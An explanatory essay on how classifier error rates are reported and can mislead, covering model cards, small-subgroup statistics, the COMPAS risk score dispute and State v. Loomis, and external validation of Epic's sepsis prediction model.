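Two of the four error rates, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, are calculated over the cases that are actually negative or actually positive. The other two are calculated over the cases the classifier flagged or left unflagged. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that were wrongly flagged, or one minus the positive predictive value. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that should have been flagged. For the fraud classifier, the false discovery rate would be 86 percent and the false omission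 rate 0.2 percent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all four rates because people disagree about which matters. Those who run a surveillance system may want it to miss nobody, while those under surveillance may care more about false alarms.

"Unitary" results cover one factor at a time, and "intersectional" results cover combinations. To show why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues recount a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma Degraffenreid accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges reasoned that a company with many female secretaries and many Black factory workers could not be discriminating, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. For the smiling detector, the intersectional results showed an unusually high false discovery rate for older men, meaning that many of those it labeled as smiling were not. The classifier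 also missed more of men's real smiles than women's.

The card also gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each figure, calculated by bootstrap resampling. The developer draws many new samples from the test photographs, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the error rate for each sample. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results. This method works well for large groups but can fail badly for small ones.

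### Small groups

The South African parliamentarians included only about 64 lighter-skinned men, and Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on them. A bootstrap interval for that error rate would run from zero to zero, showing no uncertainty, because every resample of correct answers contains only correct answers.

The better method is to find the highest true error rate at which a clean record would not be surprising. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 60 people and a true rate of 5 percent, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. So zero errors among 60 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of people tested. For the 27 or so lighter-skinned South African women, on whom Microsoft's software also made no errors, it is about 11 percent. This uncertainty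 does not undermine the audit's main finding, because Microsoft's 20.8 percent error rate on 271 darker-skinned women has an interval of roughly 16 to 26 percent, far above the rate for lighter-skinned men.

Each extra attribute makes the groups smaller. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The set includes 2,689 women, but only 620 women over 80 and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by gender, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories makes 32 groups, almost half of which have fewer than 25 members. Estimating a false negative rate takes an even larger group, because the rate is calculated only from actual positive cases. Developers commonly drop small groups or merge them into "other", so nobody learns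 how the classifier performs on them.

Testing more groups also raises the chance of a spurious finding. Suppose a classifier treated all 32 groups identically and its developer tested each for a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one spurious finding would be about 81 percent. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they cross. It then selects groups to display based on the size of each disparity and the strength of the statistical evidence for it. Setting a minimum size reduces noise but also excludes groups as small as the six Hispanic women.

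Often the deployer doesn't know who belongs to which group, or has no lawful basis for asking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear whether a dataset should include race and gender labels. They prefer labels that people chose for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as someone's perception, and advise consulting privacy and legal experts before inferring anyone's race or gender.

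Software can estimate skin tone from a photograph, but the estimate depends on the measure. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) compared two measures on a collection of faces used to train emotion detectors. Dark-skinned people made up only about 2 percent of the collection, and sensitivity differed between skin-tone groups by up to 11 percentage points. They warn that the more widely used measure may overlook disparities that affect darker-skinned people. Darker-skinned faces are still scarce in datasets years after *Gender Shades*. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit of popular face datasets, including some built specifically for testing fairness, in which none had a substantial share of the five darkest tones on a ten-tone scale.

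### Borrowing evidence from other groups

Statisticians have a long-standing remedy for small groups, which is to pull each group's figure towards the average, and to pull hardest where the evidence is thinnest. One version, which Herlihy and colleagues include in their comparison, is:

estimate = average + *w* × (observed rate − average), where *w* = *V* ÷ (*V* + *S*)

*V* is how much the true rates vary between groups, and *S* is how much the observed rate would vary by chance in a group of this size. Suppose the average false positive rate is 5 percent and true rates typically differ from it by 3 percentage points. A welfare office has wrongly flagged 3 of 25 honest people in one group, or 12 percent. Then *V* is 0.0009, *S* is about 0.0019, and *w* is 0.32, so the estimate is about 7 percent. If the office had flagged 300 of 2,500, *w* would be 0.98 and the estimate would stay close to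 12 percent.

Herlihy and colleagues also use what groups have in common. Their regression predicts a group's error rate from its gender, age band and race, along with clinical facts such as earlier hospital visits. The final estimate can differ from this prediction if the group's own data are strong enough. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore also uses data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. To test the method, they treated the results for 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and tried to recover the true figures. Their estimates were much more accurate than separate calculations for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and the confidence intervals were up to a fifth narrower without becoming unreliable.

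Borrowing information from other groups improves accuracy but introduces some bias. If a classifier treats one tiny group far worse than similar groups, the method will make the difference look smaller than it is. The method also can't make up for having too little data. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in the false negative rate, and concluded that they had too few patients to tell, rather than that the classifier missed everyone equally often. A deployer with the same results could truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference between groups, and most readers would take that to mean there was none.

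Two other methods use additional data. *SureMap* (2024) pools evidence from several organisations that buy the same model and test it on their own people, which can improve each organisation's subgroup estimates. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) uses cases whose true outcome nobody has recorded. The method estimates how likely each outcome is from the scores that several classifiers give a case, and fills in the missing outcomes accordingly. On hospital records, this cut the error in performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the recorded outcomes alone. The estimates could still be misleading if the same scores meant different things in different groups, which is one of the problems subgroup reporting is supposed to uncover.

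### What published cards contain

Model cards became the usual form of documentation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 of these cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90 percent. About 60 percent covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

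Larger studies show much worse documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,900 models on the site and found technical limitations documented for 16.7 percent and a safety risk assessment for 9.8 percent. An earlier study of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found information about bias for 18 percent.

Part of the gap probably comes from which models the researchers looked at. The site holds many models that hardly anyone uses, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Large automated counts may also miss information under unexpected headings, since Mamirov and colleagues found 97 headings for the section on how to use a model. I would put more weight on a distinction that none of these counts makes clearly.

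A model card can include evaluation metrics without giving an error rate for any group of people, and its section on bias may contain only a general warning. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to organise test results for language models, similarly cautions that its completeness scores measure how fully a developer reported a test, not how thorough the test was.

### Whether cards help affected people

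Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader for a model card. Most of them build, buy or regulate models, but the last group is "impacted individuals", who might use a card to understand a model deployed without their consent or to seek a remedy. Such people will probably rarely be able to use one. A benefit applicant flagged by a classifier would have to know that the office used it, find out which one it was, locate its card and understand terms such as "false omission rate".

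Lawyers, journalists and charities can use a model card's table of error rates on behalf of people who never see it. The women whom IBM's software mislabelled did not need to read *Gender Shades* for the product to improve. But the figures in *Gender Shades* came from independent researchers, while those in a model card come from the developer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits as well.

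Another reply is that the deployer can turn the card into an explanation for the public. It would have to do more than simplify the wording, because a card reports how a model performed on the developer's test data. A false discovery rate measured on those data would not hold in a welfare office with a different base rate. The office would need to measure the model's errors on its own applicants, at the threshold it uses, before it could tell a flagged person anything useful about the chance of a mistake.

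Even so, an applicant could directly use one item in a well-written card. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to state which kinds of error they prioritized reducing, and why. If the developer tried to miss as little fraud as possible and accepted more false alarms in return, an honest applicant would have good reason to ask the office what it did to catch those false alarms.

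## The COMPAS risk score and the dispute over which error rate to report

Model cards list several error rates because people disagree about which one matters. A famous disagreement began in 2016 over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts and corrections departments use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica and the tool's developer, Northpointe, analysed the same people's records and reached opposite conclusions about whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

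### What COMPAS predicts

COMPAS calculates its scores from a defendant's criminal file and answers to a questionnaire. It gives separate scores for different risks, such as any new offence or a violent one, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The general score is meant to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret, so neither the defendant nor the judge can see how much each answer counts.

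Probation and parole departments were the first to use risk assessment tools, to plan supervision and treatment, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Sentencing judges later began to use them too. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, and Indiana's highest court encouraged it. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that risk scores informed decisions at every stage of criminal justice, starting with the size of a bond.

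### The Broward County figures

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and searched public records for new arrests up to 1 April 2016. They matched people to records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of the 400 cases they checked. They counted defendants as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. To calculate error rates, they treated a medium or high score as a flag. The figures below are calculated from their published counts.

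| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged (medium or high score) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about the two groups, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Some critics thought a medium score should not count as a flag. Counting only high scores lowers the false positive rates to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but increases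 the ratio between them.

Northpointe replied that a flag predicted a new arrest about equally well for both groups. Sixty-three percent of the flagged Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 59 percent of the flagged white defendants. The score's accuracy was also similar for both groups.

Both sides calculated correctly. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They made up 45 percent of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, but 37 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants flagged. COMPAS also flagged 349 white defendants who had no new arrest. They made up 23 percent of the white defendants with no new arrest and 41 percent of the white defendants flagged. So Black defendants fared much worse by the first calculation, and white defendants slightly worse by the second.

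COMPAS was not very accurate by either side's figures, and its score for violent crime was even less informative than its general score. Only one in five of the people flagged by the violent-crime score were later arrested for a violent offence. That score still had a higher accuracy than the general score, 70 percent compared with 65 percent, because violent offences were rare.

### Why the measures conflict

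Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were connected. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for positive predictive value. The classifier correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR. Since PPV is the correct share of all flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore:

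(1 − *p*) × FPR ÷ (*p* × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a classifier has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people reoffend and the classifier flags 975 of them. Since only 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend, it must also flag 650 of the 1,500 who do not, a false positive rate of 43 percent. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The classifier flags 780 of the 1,200 reoffenders and 520 of the other 1,800 people, a false positive rate of 29 percent. The rates differ even though nobody designed the classifier to treat the groups differently, and equalising them would change the positive predictive value or the false negative rate in at least one group.

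The derivation uses only the four cells of the confusion matrix, so it applies equally to predictions a judge makes without a computer. It does not determine the size of the gap. The gap in Broward was 21 percentage points, wider than the 14 in this example, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black than of white defendants who had a new arrest. The defendants' records do not account for all of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

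A developer can choose which inequality to accept. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would have meant missing around 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28 percent. Equalising the false negative rates instead would leave the false positive rates unequal. Chouldechova thought it might sometimes be better to give up equal PPV, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, but then two defendants with the same score could receive different labels because of their race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which also used Broward data, found that such constraints can involve a large trade-off in practice.

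Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, without a threshold. It concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

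A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average of those with it. Then *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, because the right-hand side is then 0/0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

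A deployer could easily misuse these results to excuse unequal error rates. In the hypothetical welfare office, the two groups had equal base rates, so the gap between their false positive rates was not mathematically necessary. An office that calls its unequal error rates unavoidable should at least have to show that the base rates differ, and by how much.

### What one true figure leaves out

Officials in Broward could have told defendants, "When we label people medium or high risk, we are right about as often for Black defendants as for white defendants." They could also have said, "Among people who stay out of trouble, we label Black defendants medium or high risk almost twice as often as white defendants." The published figures support both statements, but a defendant told only the first would have had no reason to suspect the second.

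The effect of a gap in false positive rates depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova calculated that if every flagged defendant spent ten extra months in custody, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve an average of 4.5 extra months and white defendants with no new arrest 2.3. If a flag led to job training instead, the same gap would benefit Black defendants. An explanation therefore has to include what the deployer does with a flag.

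A few counts would let readers work out either error rate. Of every 100 Black defendants, COMPAS flagged 59, of whom 37 were arrested again and 22 were not. It rated the other 41 low risk, and 14 of them were arrested again. Of every 100 white defendants, it flagged 35, of whom 21 were arrested again and 14 were not. It rated the other 65 low risk, and 19 of them were arrested again.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, though, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters selected people for those counts. The records ended too early for anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 to have completed two years without an arrest. ProPublica left these people out if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, which wrongly added 998 recidivists. Without them, the base rate for all defendants falls from 45 to 36 percent. PPV falls from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from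 59 to 49 percent for white defendants.

The correction does not change the false positive rates, which depend only on people with no new arrest, and it barely changes the false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains. Northpointe had used the same data in its reply without noticing the mistake, which made its preferred measure look better than it was. On the corrected figures, about half of the flagged white defendants and 45 percent of the flagged Black defendants had no new arrest. A defendant reading the original figures would have trusted the label too much.

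### Arrests and missing outcomes

All these calculations count a new arrest as a new crime. Some people commit crimes without getting caught, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some of the people counted as false positives in Broward had probably reoffended.

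Using arrests to measure reoffending would add noise to the results without favouring any group if police caught offenders in every group equally often. Roth and Morgenstern point out that if police stop Black people more often, arrest records will make Black people look riskier than they are. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group but 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40 and 30 percent. A score could be perfectly calibrated to those records and still show a difference between the groups that doesn't exist, and more testing against arrests would not reveal the error.

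This weakens the defence based on base rates. Chouldechova's identity shows that a difference in base rates forces some inequality in the errors. But if uneven policing produced part of that difference, it also produced part of the "unavoidable" inequality. The Broward data are not enough to measure that part, because nobody recorded the crimes that police did not solve.

When a court detains a defendant, it cannot observe whether that person would have been arrested again if released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with high scores, detains 60 and releases 40, and 20 of those released have a new arrest. The observed PPV is 50 percent. If the judge had released everyone, none or all of the 60 might have had new arrests, so the true figure for the 100 could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. A court that detains the people it flags therefore cannot count its false alarms. In the welfare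 office's case, the errors that could not be counted were missed frauds.

ProPublica tried to allow for time in custody by requiring two years of information on each person who had no new arrest. But *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the data do not clearly show whom the courts detained before trial. Researchers who want to estimate what would have happened under different decisions have to make their own assumptions about who was detained.

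### State v. Loomis

Seven weeks after ProPublica published its analysis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on what judges must know about COMPAS before they use it. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences with a total of six years of confinement.

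Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the court had sentenced him on the basis of group data, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. The justices answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores, and could argue that the scores were wrong. Loomis could therefore have corrected the entry showing 12 earlier arrests, but he still could not have found out how much those arrests had raised his score.

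The justices accepted that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate. In Broward County, for example, 61 percent of men with a high score were arrested again within two years, compared with 48 percent of women. The same score can correspond to quite different rearrest rates for men and women, even when the rates are similar for two races. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which the county did not use.

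The court unanimously upheld the sentence, but it limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores must list these limits and give five cautions:

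- The developer has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.
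- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These cautions are franker than most public bodies' statements about the weaknesses of the tools they use, but they include no error rates. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders does not learn that the false positive rate in Broward was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white ones, or that Northpointe disputed that this was the right comparison. The caution about group data applies to every statistical score, so it does not help a judge tell a good score from a bad one.

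The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone, but may use it as one factor in deciding whether that person can be supervised in the community. When the judge is choosing between probation and prison, these are nearly the same decision. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. If the judge also gave other reasons, an appeal court would struggle to tell from the transcript whether the judge had considered the score or relied on it.

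Justice Abrahamson also agreed with the result but was more troubled by how little the court understood about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, which would at least show whether they had understood the warnings.

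Reactions to the ruling emphasised different parts of it. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, from equivant, the company that Northpointe had become part of, presented the ruling as approval for using COMPAS in sentencing. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), a republished ProPublica article, led with the court's concerns and the need for warnings. *2015-16 Term*, a digest of Wisconsin appeals, noted that the developer had said he did not design COMPAS for sentencing and would not disclose the algorithm.

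The court did not order anyone to measure whether the cautions changed judges' decisions, and Loomis's own case gives some reason to doubt that they do. His sentencing report already included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation. This is only one case, and the judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. If that is true, the score had no effect for the warning to prevent, but Loomis had no way to test the judge's claim.

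### Validation since 2016

The court expected officials to revise the cautions as new evidence arrived, and to remove or rewrite the one about Wisconsin after a local study. The evidence from other states was mixed. Reviewers in California advised against using COMPAS on individuals in 2007. Three years later, a validation study there found that the general score met the conventional standard for predictive accuracy but the violence score did not. New York's study was favourable. Abrahamson cited research in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. Defendants might find that comparison more useful than an accuracy figure, because they can understand and check all four facts.

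Much of the later research has reused ProPublica's Broward data instead of collecting new cases. Barenstein thought in 2019 that it had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still used it as a case study. Some researchers now add a warning, as in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which presents its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work because the data contain no reliable record of who reoffended.

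Researchers can use data from 2013 and 2014 to test whether a new statistical method works as intended. But policing, the population and the software may all have changed since then, so those data are not enough to establish how often the score is wrong for people assessed in 2026. To tell someone how often it is wrong in her county, the court that uses the score would need recent local outcomes, broken down by group and including what happened to the people the court released.

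Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, suggest that agencies weight each kind of error and minimise the weighted total, while allowing only a small difference in false negative rates between groups. That limit would not protect the people at the centre of the COMPAS dispute, because false positive rates can differ widely even when false negative rates are equal, as in the example with 3,000 people in each group. But an agency that followed the proposal would have to write down how many false positives it was willing to accept for each reoffender it caught, and a defendant's lawyer could then challenge that number.

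## Two hospital systems whose test results did not carry over

A hospital can check its predictions more easily than a court can, because it usually finds out within days whether a patient fell ill. But hundreds of American hospitals were already using an automatic sepsis alert when researchers at one of them found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Another system had read eye photographs about as well as specialists in tests, but in ordinary clinics in Thailand it gave no grade for a fifth of the pictures nurses took. Both developers had tested their systems, but the tests differed from everyday use in ways that mattered to patients.

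### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model used each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and Epic suggested alerting staff at a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

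Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33 percent, positive predictive value was 12 percent, and the model raised alerts in 18 percent of hospitalisations. For every 1,000 hospital stays, the model would flag about 180, and roughly 22 of those patients would develop sepsis. Another 44 or so patients would develop it without an alert beforehand.

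Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before switching the model on. Adjusting the threshold would not have changed the main finding, because the AUC does not depend on a threshold. Retraining the model on local records might have changed it, and Epic later made that possible. But if the model needs local tuning, a hospital that has not tuned it has no reason to expect the AUC on the fact sheet.

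### Why the figures differed

Epic and the Michigan researchers counted different patients as septic. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals record to get paid and which contain little information about when an illness began. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

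Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition of sepsis can change a model's test results. They compared one set of scores, produced by a later version of the model for 198,494 patient visits in the Mass General Brigham hospital system, with three standard definitions. This gave three AUCs, any of which a developer could truthfully advertise. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use, 2.9 percent of the visits involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.89. Under a definition based on federal rules for hospital quality, the figures were 1.2 percent and 0.94. Under the definition public-health officials use for surveillance, they were 2.0 percent and 0.85.

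The model gives each patient dozens of scores, so a tester also has to decide which ones to count. Most tests use only the highest score from each hospital stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this with hour-by-hour scoring on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston, again using the later version. They first took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. For each hour of each stay, they then checked whether a patient with that recent score developed sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

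Scoring by patient makes the model look better because the tester knows how each stay ended. If a patient sets off three false alarms on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alarms are left out of the results. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms. A nurse who gets an alert doesn't know whether the patient will later develop sepsis, so the hourly figure is closer to her experience. That figure still depends on choices such as the eight-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues obtained a much better result, 0.84, when they assessed individual scores over the same period. Their hospitals had trained the model on their own patients, which the Boston researchers had not done.

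Tuttle and colleagues also simulated silencing the system for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for excessive alerts. The AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced alerts that would have been useful.

Even an alert that comes before sepsis officially begins may give doctors no new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the original model's performance on 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan three times, each time removing more of the later scores.

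| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the hospitalisations with sepsis, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to detect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The original model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could therefore raise the patient's score, and the model would appear to predict what the doctor already believed. This problem is called label leakage, which means that a model's input data contains information that gives away the answer. A model with this problem can perform very well in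 a test on old records but be of little help to the staff who produced them.

Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting earlier is harder because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.06 more, and its reliance on doctors' decisions may account for that difference. All of these patients came from one medical centre, but the finding fits earlier research cited in the paper, in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model.

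### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of emergency-department visits at one hospital, in which the new version had an AUC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77.

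*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model beforehand. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found, for each one, the threshold at which the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
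|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

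The new version did better than the old one at all four systems. The AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported also held up this time, and two of the four systems did better than that. Local training is a plausible reason. But a score of 20 would have set off an alert only in Michigan, so a patient told only that she "scored 20" could not have judged her risk from that.

These results also show why a hospital should not combine another hospital's error rates with its own base rate. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, which on its own would lower the positive predictive value. With Michigan's false positive rate, only about 6 percent of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. In fact, 20 percent were, because the model raised far fewer false alarms there. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to recognise in people who arrive with it than in those who develop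 it during a complicated stay, and Michigan had more patients who developed it during their stay.

The 60 percent figure excludes some patients with sepsis, as the last row of the table shows. The model cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a result was available. In Michigan this removed 30 percent of the cases. The model caught 60 percent of the rest, or about 42 percent of all patients with sepsis. Leaving these patients out may have done them little harm, since their doctors had evidently begun to suspect an infection, but it would be wrong to tell the public that the model "catches 60 percent of sepsis."

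It is less certain how far Epic has solved the leakage problem. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, the AUCs fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues likewise reported no significant deterioration, but under the Sepsis-3 definition their AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate test. This drop matters because that test was the first sign of suspicion in 47 percent of the Michigan cases that Kamran and colleagues studied.

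A warning before the official onset of sepsis may still come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. At Emory, the median warning came less than two hours before onset. But clinicians may be quicker to act on a written case than on a busy ward, and Emory's correct alerts typically came 1.4 hours before its doctors ordered tests or treatment.

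Error rates differed greatly by age. Tuttle and colleagues used one threshold for all patients, and the overall false positive rate was 12 percent, but it was below 1 percent for patients under 34 and 32 percent for those over 69. Sensitivity also rose with age, from 35 percent in the youngest group to 67 percent in the oldest, although the youngest group had only 54 cases. The researchers found similar performance across racial groups.

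None of these evaluations showed that the revised model saves lives. One hospital reported 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis after introducing alerts based on the Epic model, but Dutta and colleagues warn that the comparison was prone to bias. When staff look harder for sepsis, they find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

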